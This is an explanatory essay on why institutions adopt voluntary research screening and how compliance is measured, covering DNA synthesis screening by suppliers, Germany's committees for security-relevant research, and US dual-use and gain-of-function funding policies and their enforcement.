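# Voluntary research screening: why institutions adopt it and what predicts compliance

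## What voluntary research screening is and how its uptake is measured

In voluntary research screening, universities, laboratories and companies check their own work for uses that could cause serious harm. A university may review a virus experiment before it begins. A company that sells made-to-order DNA may compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and an AI developer may test a new model for hazardous abilities before releasing it. Some institutions screen thoroughly, some announce checks but do little, and others never start. People disagree about why institutions differ, and the answer affects how governments write the rules, because officials who trust scientists to police themselves will issue guidance, while those who trust only penalties will ask for a statute.

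A self-screening regime is a set of rules under which an institution checks its own research, products or customers for dangerous uses. For example, a virologist at an American university might want to know which changes would let a bird virus infect mammals. If the university receives federal money for biology, the project falls under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Before applying for a grant, the virologist compares the plan with seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or changing the range of hosts it infects, and attests in writing whether the work could produce any of them and do serious damage to society. This plan could, so it goes to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The committee weighs the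 risks and benefits. If a federal agency is considering the grant, the committee also writes a plan of safeguards and changes to the experiment, such as replacing the live virus with a version that cannot reproduce. A federal panel then makes a recommendation to the agency, and the committee reviews the work at least once a year after it begins.

Researchers' own colleagues do much of this checking. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness arm of the US health department, justifies institutional review on the ground that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories. The drawback is that the university whose committee might stop an experiment would also receive the grant for it.

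### From recommendation to law

Screening regimes differ in what happens to an institution that refuses to take part. Under a pure recommendation, nothing happens. ASPR's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set out voluntary baseline standards for DNA sellers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that Britain's 2024 guidance is also voluntary.

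Membership rules are slightly more binding. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is an industry group whose members commit to a common screening protocol. One member, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, advertises its membership to customers alongside its own attestation of compliance, which it promises to update if it stops complying. A company that stopped screening would risk its standing as a member, but it could still sell DNA.

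A funding condition is a requirement for receiving or keeping research money. A law binds even institutions that don't seek funding or membership. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill, for instance, would make it an offence for DNA providers to ignore the screening rules, and the European Commission has also proposed binding duties.

The same activity can sit at different points on this range. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) reports that Germany's national ethics council recommended legislation on research open to misuse, while the national academy of sciences and the main research funder preferred to build on scientific self-regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how DNA screening in the United States moved from industry custom towards executive and legislative action. The categories can also overlap. Under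 the 2026 US research policy, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, but refusing may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts.

Funding conditions and membership rules are both "voluntary mandates", because an institution may decline the money or the membership but must screen if it accepts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has long worked this way. In a compliance notice, NIH (2002) reminded universities that any NIH support for recombinant DNA research (work that joins genetic material from different sources) brings all such research at the institution under its safety guidelines, including privately funded projects. The institution must also set up and register a biosafety committee. The University of Oregon warns its researchers in training slides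 that these "guidelines" are a condition of funding, and that the university can lose its NIH funding over a breach. A biologist paid by a private foundation may therefore have to follow rules that the university's administrators accepted years earlier.

How free the original choice was depends on the alternatives. A large research university can hardly run its biology departments without federal grants, but a DNA company with only private customers can ignore a federal funding rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the White House's November 2026 screening policy for leaving out such companies.

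### Three levels of uptake

Uptake is the share of the institutions a regime is aimed at that take part in it. The figure means little without the level of participation it measures. An institution has formally adopted screening if it has signed up, published a policy or named a committee. It has implemented screening if it carries out the checks its policy describes. Screening is effective if those checks find the cases they are meant to find.

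Measured uptake depends on what counts as compliance. In a hypothetical regime covering 100 universities, an auditor finds that 80 have published a policy and named a committee. Records show that 50 of those committees review the proposals the policy covers, while the other 30 have never met or have met only once, to approve their terms of reference. The auditor then submits ten test proposals, each with a concealed hazard, to each of the 50 active committees, and 20 committees catch at least nine. Uptake is therefore 80% if measured by published policies and named committees, 50% by active review, and 20% by performance on the test. A minister could accurately cite the highest figure and a critic the lowest. The 20% also depends on the pass mark, since more committees would have passed if they had needed to catch only seven.

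The 30 universities with idle committees show symbolic compliance, which is formal adoption with little or no change in what an institution does. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), a review of research on organisations, distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which describes the 30 universities whose committees work but miss the hazards. The two gaps need different remedies, because pressure may get an idle committee to start working but will not teach a committee to recognise a dangerous experiment.

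Symbolic compliance can happen in good faith, as when a small college names a committee and then finds that nobody has the time or training to run it. But institutions can also benefit from complying only symbolically. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, observes that US law in several fields reduces the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, and finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

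Evidence becomes harder to obtain at each level. Anyone can read on the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page that certain experiments must go before its review committee, but such a page doesn't show how many proposals a committee has read. Records are needed to prove implementation. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes adding standard questions about misuse to the application forms for ethics and biosafety review, which would leave a record for every project. To show that screening is effective, an institution has to test it on cases where the right answer is already known.

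Some targets separate how many companies screen from how well they do it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of DNA and benchtop-synthesiser suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The 90% seems more likely to refer only to companies that screen. If so, just meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of all companies screen effectively.

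Institutions do not always move through the levels in order, and their practice can go beyond formal requirements. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who work in biosafety and biosecurity in the United States. Of the 180 respondents at academic institutions, 93 said that their workplace reviewed experiments that the federal dual-use policy did not cover. Implementation also varies in degree. Zakaria and colleagues object to treating adoption of DNA screening as all or nothing, and describe screening as a spectrum that begins with a basic sequence check and simple questions about the customer.

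### Why uptake figures mislead

Measured uptake depends on whether one counts companies or orders. Suppose that ten of 100 DNA companies fill 90% of all orders, and that only those ten screen. Uptake is then 10% by company and 90% by order volume. The volume figure better indicates how many ordinary orders are screened. But a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the other 90 companies matter more for assessing that risk. For this reason, Zakaria and colleagues count companies, and find that 69 out of more than 700 worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. That count necessarily misses any company that screens without announcing it.

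The denominator of an uptake rate may also include institutions with nothing to screen. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 231 respondents said that their workplace did no research subject to the federal dual-use policy, and 126 said that it did. It would be unfair to count a teaching college without a pathogen laboratory as non-compliant, but excluding it means trusting its own judgement that it has nothing to review, and a screening regime is supposed to test that judgement.

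Self-reporting is a further source of error, since the people who describe a safeguard are often the people who run it. Gillum and colleagues asked respondents to rate their institution's channels for reporting rule-breaking on a scale from one to five. Government staff gave an average of 4.05 and commercial staff 3.35, a gap that could reflect better channels or more generous raters. Survey answers can also conflict with outside records. Respondents from at least 49 institutions said their workplace did experiments with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning dangerous germs that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, but only three institutions had submitted such work for federal review. The respondents may have read the definition more broadly than the government did, most of the work may have had no federal funding and so needed no review, or the government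 may have been missing most of what it should have seen. Gillum and colleagues say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

Surveys also miss the institutions that never answer. The survey went to 1,096 people, and 541 of them (49.4%) replied at least in part. If half the people surveyed reply and 80% of those report a working committee, the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others had one, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below 80%, because people at well-run institutions have less reason to avoid a questionnaire. The mailing list adds to the bias. The researchers drew it from a professional biosafety association and the NIH's list of biosafety committee contacts, so an institution with no link to either had no chance to reply. People who do reply can still skip awkward questions. When asked whether their workplace did research that might generate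 enhanced pathogens, 159 of the 520 US respondents gave no usable answer and another 44 did not know.

Even a perfect measurement of uptake would not explain why some institutions screen and others do not. A predictor of compliance is a feature that tends to accompany screening, but changing that feature would change the amount of screening only if it is also a cause. Among respondents whose workplace had a single biosafety professional, 20% said that it reviewed experiments beyond the federal policy, compared with 56% where there were five or more. Hiring may have led to the extra reviews, but it is just as possible that universities with a lot of hazardous research both employ more staff and find more to review. In that case, adding a post at a university with little hazardous research would change little. Gillum and colleagues call four the optimal team size, but a survey taken at one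 moment cannot support that conclusion. A better test would be for a funder to pay for extra staff at randomly chosen universities and compare them with the rest. A government deciding what to pay for needs to know what causes screening, although a predictor is enough for an inspector deciding where to look first.

### Five fields and five explanations

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. The narrower official US category, dual-use research of concern, covers life-science work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misused, with broad consequences for health, farming, the environment or national security. University committees do much of the screening.

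Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Supporters of research that makes pathogens more dangerous say it helps prepare for epidemics, while opponents say it could start one. Governments have at times paused their funding for it, as the United States did in May 2025.

In DNA synthesis screening, sellers of made-to-order DNA check what is ordered and who orders it. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff look into the customer if something matches. Screening matters because synthetic DNA can be used to build a virus.

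Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, materials or technical knowledge go abroad. A university must usually work out for itself whether a shipment or a foreign collaboration needs a licence, so it screens its own work under threat of legal penalties.

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The developer writes the rules and also runs many of the tests.

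People hold five competing views on why institutions in these fields screen. Supporters of professional self-regulation hold that scientists and companies screen when their peers treat it as part of good work. Others expect institutions to screen when a grant they need depends on it. Advocates of legal penalties argue that only a law will influence those that need neither the grant nor their peers' approval. The capacity view is that many institutions that don't screen are willing to, but lack the staff, tools and clear rules to do it. Critics of strict mandates warn that heavy demands can drive institutions out of a screening regime, or prevent valuable research, without making anyone safer.

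## The case for self-regulation and the record of DNA synthesis screening

Supporters of professional self-regulation argue that the people who do hazardous work are best placed to judge it. A virologist planning an experiment, or a molecular biologist reviewing an unusual DNA order, may see a route to misuse that legislators have not thought of. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, and its main research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), made this case in *Recommendations for Handling Security-Relevant Research* (2014), arguing that law can cover the risks of research only to a limited extent and that researchers' knowledge and freedom give them duties beyond obeying the law.

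A 2004 US law illustrates what supporters of self-regulation fear from legislators. Congress made it a crime to synthesise or acquire smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law's definition of the virus included any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that DNA manufacturers feared they might abet a serious felony by filling an order. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

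Supporters also say that private rules are quicker to revise. The US government issued guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010, began a review in 2018, let that review lapse, and published a new version only in October 2023. The suppliers' own consortium updated its protocol in 2017 and again in 2020, when it recommended screening pools of short DNA strands. But the 2017 update came eight years after the consortium's first protocol. The government's guidance was also voluntary, and officials had preferred it to legislation partly because it would be easier to update, so making rules voluntary evidently does not ensure that they are updated promptly.

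Under self-regulation, peers and customers are supposed to penalize companies that don't follow the rules. A scandal at one DNA company would damage the others, so each has a reason to care how its rivals behave. Cautious customers may also prefer a supplier that follows a common standard. Peer pressure can cross borders more easily than law. China has no national policy on DNA screening, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Companies that start early can also influence later law, because officials may borrow procedures that already work.

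### How DNA suppliers came to screen

Blue Heron Biotech, which John Mulligan founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen its DNA orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try Blackwatch, a program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing. Blackwatch compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to health or farming. The company could run the program without sending customers' confidential sequences to an outside database, and staff followed up serious matches. The need for screening became clearer in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without using a live virus.

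Many suppliers still screened only some orders or none. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. The reporter had consulted scientists to minimize the hazard. Suppliers generally didn't screen orders that short, because short sequences match many harmless organisms, but the story led to calls for tighter regulation.

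That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. The International Association Synthetic Biology, which five German companies founded in 2007, had more success. Under its draft code of conduct, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would determine the closest match. If that match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA.

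Having experts check orders was expensive, and as the price of DNA fell, each order left less money to pay for it. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed using only software to compare orders with a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. This would be faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. *Nature* described the dispute as a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already used better methods, and by September the two companies had withdrawn their proposal.

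On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its Harmonized Screening Protocol closely resembled the German code and kept the review by a human expert. Members agreed to compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with a public databank such as GenBank. They would also translate the DNA into protein and search again, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. An expert would review each match and then accept the order, ask for further checks on the customer, or refuse it. Members would keep the records for eight years.

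Two large manufacturers backed the cheaper standard, so its defeat is the best evidence in this history that peer pressure works. But federal officials had been working on guidance since 2007, and the manufacturers may have expected them to reject a method with no human review.

The US health department published its draft guidance eight days after the consortium's founding, and the final version in October 2010. The department asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to verify every customer, look for warning signs, and follow up whenever a 200-letter stretch of an order resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. Compliance was voluntary, even when the DNA went to federally funded laboratories. Some people in the industry complained that companies already met a higher standard. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary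 compliance was widespread, but argued that companies would have a strong incentive to comply if federal grantees had to buy from suppliers that screened.

### Why the companies acted

The motive was partly conscience. Mulligan told the biotechnology magazine GEN that Blue Heron realized early on that gene synthesis could give people access to lethal pathogens, and did not want to enable that. The company's trial of Blackwatch fits this account, because it seems to have begun before the smallpox law and the *Guardian* story.

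Other motives were more self-interested. In *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) connect the consortium's founding to uncertainty about who would be liable if someone used a company's DNA in a biological weapon. Even with no duty to screen, a supplier could break existing law by sending a regulated sequence to an unauthorised customer. Epstein and colleagues think firms probably also saw the *Guardian* story as a warning about bad publicity.

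The founders of the 2006 group also wanted to influence regulation. They hoped to have sound rules in place before anything went wrong and to avoid more laws like the smallpox statute. They had some success. The health department considered existing industry protocols when it wrote its 2010 guidance, and its 2023 guidance adopted the consortium's term "bona fide" for the customers who may buy dangerous sequences.

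All these motives favoured the same action, so it's impossible to tell from the history how much each contributed. A manager who feared prison would have bought the same software as one who feared an epidemic. But the companies organised themselves while politicians and officials were openly discussing regulation, and they might not have done as much if governments had ruled out legislation from the start.

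### What suppliers told interviewers in 2023

For a later study, *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) contacted 56 DNA suppliers and related organisations to ask what they did, and carried out interviews between September and November 2023. Eighteen took part, including 14 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and the consortium itself. Among the rest, 13 never replied, 15 declined, four declined but offered some information, and six stopped responding while arrangements were being made.

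Most suppliers followed a similar routine of customer checks, database searches and human review, but they differed on the shortest sequence they would screen. Six members used the 200-letter threshold in the consortium's protocol. The others screened everything or set their own threshold between 20 and 60 letters. A lower threshold catches more but creates more false matches for staff to review, so these companies took on extra work that the protocol did not require. They may have done so out of concern about misuse, or because they expected the standard to tighten, since the government had already proposed a threshold of 50.

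Screening was weaker for oligonucleotides, the short single strands that laboratories buy in large quantities. Three of the seven organisations that made them did not screen them, although a skilled buyer can assemble such strands into genes. Only four respondents were certain that their company required staff to report suspicious orders to the FBI.

Seven suppliers evaluated their own screening, either regularly or at random. Most ran a test set of known dangerous sequences, and some asked a trusted outsider to try to get an order past the system. Some of the suppliers that did no evaluation were new companies without settled procedures to evaluate. Others thought that automation made testing unnecessary, or that staff would notice any errors while reviewing flagged orders. Kane and Parker reply that such reviews expose false alarms but can't reveal a dangerous order that the software failed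 to flag. The consortium required each company to run a test set when it joined, but required no further tests.

Suppliers were surprisingly relaxed about the cost of screening. Three with in-house databases did not find it too costly. The other established consortium members noticed the expense, and a few said the largest part was staff time spent on flagged orders. Many considered the expense reasonable compared with the consequences of producing something dangerous, and seven organisations passed at least part of it on to customers. Kane and Parker count this acceptance as a success for industry norms. But a company that found screening unaffordable would probably not have joined the consortium or agreed to an interview. Six years earlier, DiEuliis and colleagues had warned that screening was taking up a growing share of the price of DNA, and that companies that screened risked becoming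 uncompetitive.

Kane and Parker acknowledge that their respondents were probably among the most responsible companies, and that practice elsewhere is likely to be less rigorous, "perhaps much less". None of the three respondents outside the consortium made new genes from scratch, and two followed no screening rules because they believed none applied to their products. The study therefore can't compare gene makers inside and outside the consortium, or show whether membership makes companies screen or whether companies that already screen are the ones that join.

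### Most of the market, a tenth of the companies

Voluntary screening appears widespread when measured by market share but uncommon when measured by number of companies. Consortium members are said to account for about 80% of the market, but in the count already cited from Zakaria and colleagues, 69 of more than 700 companies, just under 10%, had publicly identifiable screening.

The first figure goes back to the consortium's founding announcement, available online as Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The five founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. At the time, GEN put the number of gene synthesis companies worldwide at between 40 and 50, so the founders made up only 10% to 12.5% of the industry by number. The two modern figures can likewise both be true because a few large manufacturers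 make most of the genes.

The figures also cover different businesses. The 700 suppliers come from a map by IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which includes third-party vendors and makers of benchtop synthesisers, the machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. The 80% originally referred to gene synthesis alone. A vendor with no screening policy may be reselling DNA that a consortium member has already screened, so the map would show a gap where there is none for that order. A company that sells only oligonucleotides would count among the 700 but would not be included in an estimate of gene synthesis capacity.

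There is some reason to doubt the 80% figure. DiEuliis and colleagues gave the same share in 2017, when the consortium had 11 members. It also appears in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American engineering biology group. The report attributes the figure to the consortium and adds that nobody knows what proportion of commercial DNA is screened. Membership may have grown in step with the market, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate. Either way, a member's share of capacity doesn't show what share of its orders it screens, particularly if many of those orders are for short strands.

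The count of 69 has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out companies that screen without publicising it, and there may be many of them. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron is easy to find because it advertises its attestation. But only two of the consortium organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed were willing to share their screening procedures in full. Some suppliers described their procedures only to customers or partners, and others told nobody. Secrecy can be sensible, since publishing a procedure may help a buyer evade it.

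Some of the companies that don't mention screening do not screen. Zakaria and colleagues cite interviews in 15 African countries in which researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. The 69 companies are therefore best described as those that publicly claim to screen. Some may do less than they claim, and only test purchases could establish whether they do.

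Mehta and Hopkins describe a similar divide by size, with major providers commonly screening by 2024 and smaller ones doing so inconsistently. One would expect self-regulation to produce this pattern, because a large manufacturer has a reputation to protect and takes part in the consortium, whereas a small reseller may never hear from a journalist, regulator or competitor about its screening.

### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

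The German experience shows how self-regulation works without price competition, because universities don't lose orders to cheaper rivals, although a slow review can still let another researcher publish first. The German system grew out of an international dispute in 2012 over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Leopoldina and DFG's *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (2016) reports that the government asked the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, whether existing rules were enough.

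In May 2014 the council recommended a legal definition of dual-use research of concern and a central commission that scientists would have to consult before receiving public or private money for such work. Seven weeks later the DFG and the Leopoldina published an alternative in which each institution would write its own ethics rules and set up its own committee. They defended self-regulation as closer to the subject and more flexible. Like the DNA companies, they organised while others were calling for a law, but they had appointed their working group the year before the council reported. Salloch sides with the critics, arguing that professional self-governance does too little to protect biosecurity.

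To promote the committees, DFG and Leopoldina created a joint committee, which first met in February 2015 and published model statutes in 2016. DFG and Leopoldina issued an extended version in December 2025. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that at least 122 committees or comparable bodies were advising more than 300 research institutions by September 2024. Growth had levelled off over the previous two years, and another 24 institutions were planning or discussing a committee. Capacity is more limited than this coverage suggests, since 15 Bavarian universities share one committee and about a third of the institutions rely on a commissioner instead of a permanent committee.

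The caseload is small. Four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 16 a year for the whole country, and nine of those cases ended in an outright negative opinion. In the latest survey, 11 of the 59 committees at the institutions that answered reported advising on at least 30 projects in total during 2022 and 2023, so about four in five apparently had no such case in those two years. Half of the contact persons did not reply, so the true total is probably higher.

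Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert regard research of serious concern as a rare exception, which would explain why many committees have no cases to discuss. But researchers may also not know where to go. Contact persons rated their committee's visibility within the institution below 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a quarter rated it below 30.

Some committees that received cases gave demanding advice. They told researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens to bring risky results back for another assessment before publishing. In some cases they recommended stricter laboratory containment than the responsible state authority had specified. This is good evidence that specialists can see dangers that general rules miss. However, the committees usually only advise, and leave the decision to the researcher or the institution's leadership. The Jülich research centre goes further by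 requiring researchers with security-relevant projects to consult the committee, and the department that handles outside funding helps enforce this.

The DFG also had some influence over the universities it urged to regulate themselves, because it awarded their grants. It asks applicants to check their projects for possible misuse. Those who see a direct risk must weigh it against the benefits in writing, and must attach the committee's opinion if their university's rules require one. Some of the federal research ministry's funding calls have required applicants to involve their institution's committee, if there is one, before applying. The higher education laws of four German states also require research ethics committees to be involved.

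These funding rules put little direct pressure on a university to create a committee, and applicants at a university without one even have one less step to complete. But under the DFG's binding guidelines on good research practice, institutions are also responsible for their researchers' conduct and should set up suitable structures. A university president could reasonably have concluded that the country's main funder expected a committee. If that expectation mattered, institutions that depend heavily on DFG grants should have set up committees sooner than others, but the joint committee's latest survey did not include a question about funding.

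## The case for funding conditions and the record of dual-use research oversight

The German Research Foundation could influence universities partly because it awarded their grants. Advocates of funding conditions want to make that influence explicit. A funder already has a contract with every institution it supports, and can add a duty to the next award without waiting for a legislature. Losing federal grants may also force a university to close laboratories, which is a more serious consequence than the loss of standing among peers that may follow from ignoring a professional code.

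NIH (2026) is using this freedom to widen the biosafety rules attached to its awards. An August 2026 draft would extend them beyond recombinant and synthetic genetic material to toxins, prions, and unmodified microbes that cause human disease. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, through an official authorized to sign for it, instead of registering a biosafety committee and filing annual updates. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would expire after four years.

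Funders can also put pressure on DNA suppliers through the suppliers' customers, as the J. Craig Venter Institute suggested in 2015. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, NIH grantees have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy.

But if officials can make a rule without a legislature, they can withdraw it the same way, as American universities found in 2025.

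### From the 2012 policy to the 2025 executive order

The bird flu experiments that led to Germany's committees also prompted the first US policy, in March 2012. It required federal agencies to search the projects they were funding for any that used one of 15 dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and might produce one of seven effects, such as drug resistance. When an agency found such a project, it worked out a plan with the university to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the research or end the grant. Universities had no duty to look for these projects themselves, so they faced no penalty for waiting until an agency contacted them.

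A second policy, which the government issued in September 2014 and brought into force a year later, made universities responsible for the search. It applied to any institution that took federal money for life-science research and worked with one of the 15 agents, even if a private funder paid for that work. The institution had to name a contact person, train its researchers and set up a review committee. Researchers who used a listed agent had to refer their projects to the committee, which decided whether any of the seven effects applied and whether the work was dual-use research of concern. The institution then had 30 days to notify the funder and 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risk. If it did nothing, the government could suspend or end funding for the project and other life-science research at the same institution.

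Even with this threat, the system relied on institutions to check themselves. The National Science Foundation's terms, which appear in the Center for Cellular Construction's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, made grantees responsible for monitoring their research and putting safeguards in place. In 2017 the White House added guidance for federal departments to review certain projects on enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding them.

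In May 2024 the government merged these rules into one policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The researcher would make a first assessment, the university's committee would check it, and a federal department would review the most dangerous projects. Possible penalties again included loss of funding for other life-science work at the institution. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and types of experiment needing review and would place substantial new burdens on institutions. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that the American framework was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world, and that each of its policies had taken years of development and consultation.

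On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* rescinded the agency's plans for carrying out the 2024 policy. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but did not appear until 20 July 2026.

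Universities' behavior in between is a rough test of whether they screen only because a funder requires it. At least one kept its committee going. In January 2026, the University of North Texas Health approved a new version of its *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which drew the committee's members from the university's biosafety committee. However, the charter still described the committee as a federal mandate, and the executive order had promised a new policy, so disbanding the committee would have made little sense even if the university screened only because a funder required it. A better test would need a period in which universities expected the requirement never to return.

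The comparison with Germany is also inconclusive. American universities created committees under threat of losing grants, but German institutions created theirs under much weaker pressure from their funders. A funding condition therefore seems unnecessary for committees to form, but it may still affect whether they do anything and whether reluctant universities create them.

### How the July 2026 policy works

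NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the new policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. government will not fund a project that seeks one of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if the result could do serious damage to society. A project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and an agency may fund it after a review. The policy does not quantify either phrase, although the difference between them may decide whether a project can receive money.

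The new US policy no longer uses the list of 15 agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply because biologists know which agents they hold and inspectors can check, but it misses dangerous work on agents that aren't on it. Without a list, researchers have to predict what their experiments might do, and *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording too vague.

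Before the university submits a grant application, the lead researcher on every life-science proposal must attest in writing whether the work falls into either category. A botanist who studies ferns has to sign, as does a virologist who studies bird flu. Most biologists never had to answer this question under the 2014 policy, but a researcher who overlooks a hazard now will have signed a statement that the work falls into neither category.

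If the work may fall into either category, the researcher and the university's review entity weigh its risks and benefits before applying. A plan of safeguards is needed only once an agency is considering the proposal. This saves a lot of work because agencies reject many proposals on scientific grounds. The plan may change the experiment, limit access to the laboratory, or require the researcher to warn a journal before submitting a manuscript.

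A designated university official then certifies that each application is accurate and truthful, and the university attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's attestation is correct. If the researcher breaks the rules, the government may treat this as a violation by the university too.

Researchers and administrators have different incentives when deciding whether to flag a project. A virologist who flags one faces a long review and may lose the grant. An administrator who lets a dangerous project through puts the whole university's life-science funding at risk, but loses much less if a harmless project is delayed. Researchers are therefore likely to flag too few projects and administrators too many. Which tendency prevails probably depends on who knows more about the experiment, usually the researcher.

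The funding agency then reads the attestations for the proposals it is considering and looks for hazards that the university missed. Potential gain-of-function projects go to a single independent review body for the whole government, with members from fields such as molecular biology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent cases, and must publish an annual report. It is independent of the applicants, but the agencies that fund research set it up, and government officials sit on it.

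The researcher's duties continue after the award. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise such a change can bring the same loss of funding as hiding it.

The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers declare that there is no such hazard. Without these audits, a project that nobody flags would get little outside attention. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none without breaching it.

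Random audits also require many reviews to find rare mistakes. Suppose that agencies receive 20,000 negative attestations in a year and that ten of them are wrong. Auditing a quarter would take 5,000 reviews, or about 20 every working day, and would catch two or three of the ten on average, even if the auditors never missed anything. The same staff would probably find more by concentrating on virology and skipping low-risk work such as research on ferns. Random audits look better as a deterrent. If the body audited a quarter of attestations, a researcher who signed one false attestation a year for four years would have a 68% chance of having at least one of them audited. If it audited only 5%, the chance would be 19%.

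An institution that violates its oversight, tracking or reporting duties may immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Such a severe penalty may be a less believable threat, because officials would hesitate to close a large university's laboratories over one false form. But in January 2025 the health department barred a smaller organisation, the New York non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, from federal funding for five years, partly because it had not produced the records of a Wuhan laboratory to which it had passed NIH money.

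### What a false certification can cost

The policy also uses the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty that now exceeds $14,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university official who signs hundreds of certifications without reading them could still be liable.

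A falsehood counts under the act only if it is "material", which means that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A university might argue that a mistaken attestation was immaterial because NIH would have funded the project anyway. The 2026 policy is meant to block this defence by having recipients confirm in their award terms that compliance is material to payment, but it may only partly succeed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. Courts also consider how agencies act, so if an agency keeps paying universities that it knows are in breach, a defendant can cite this as evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

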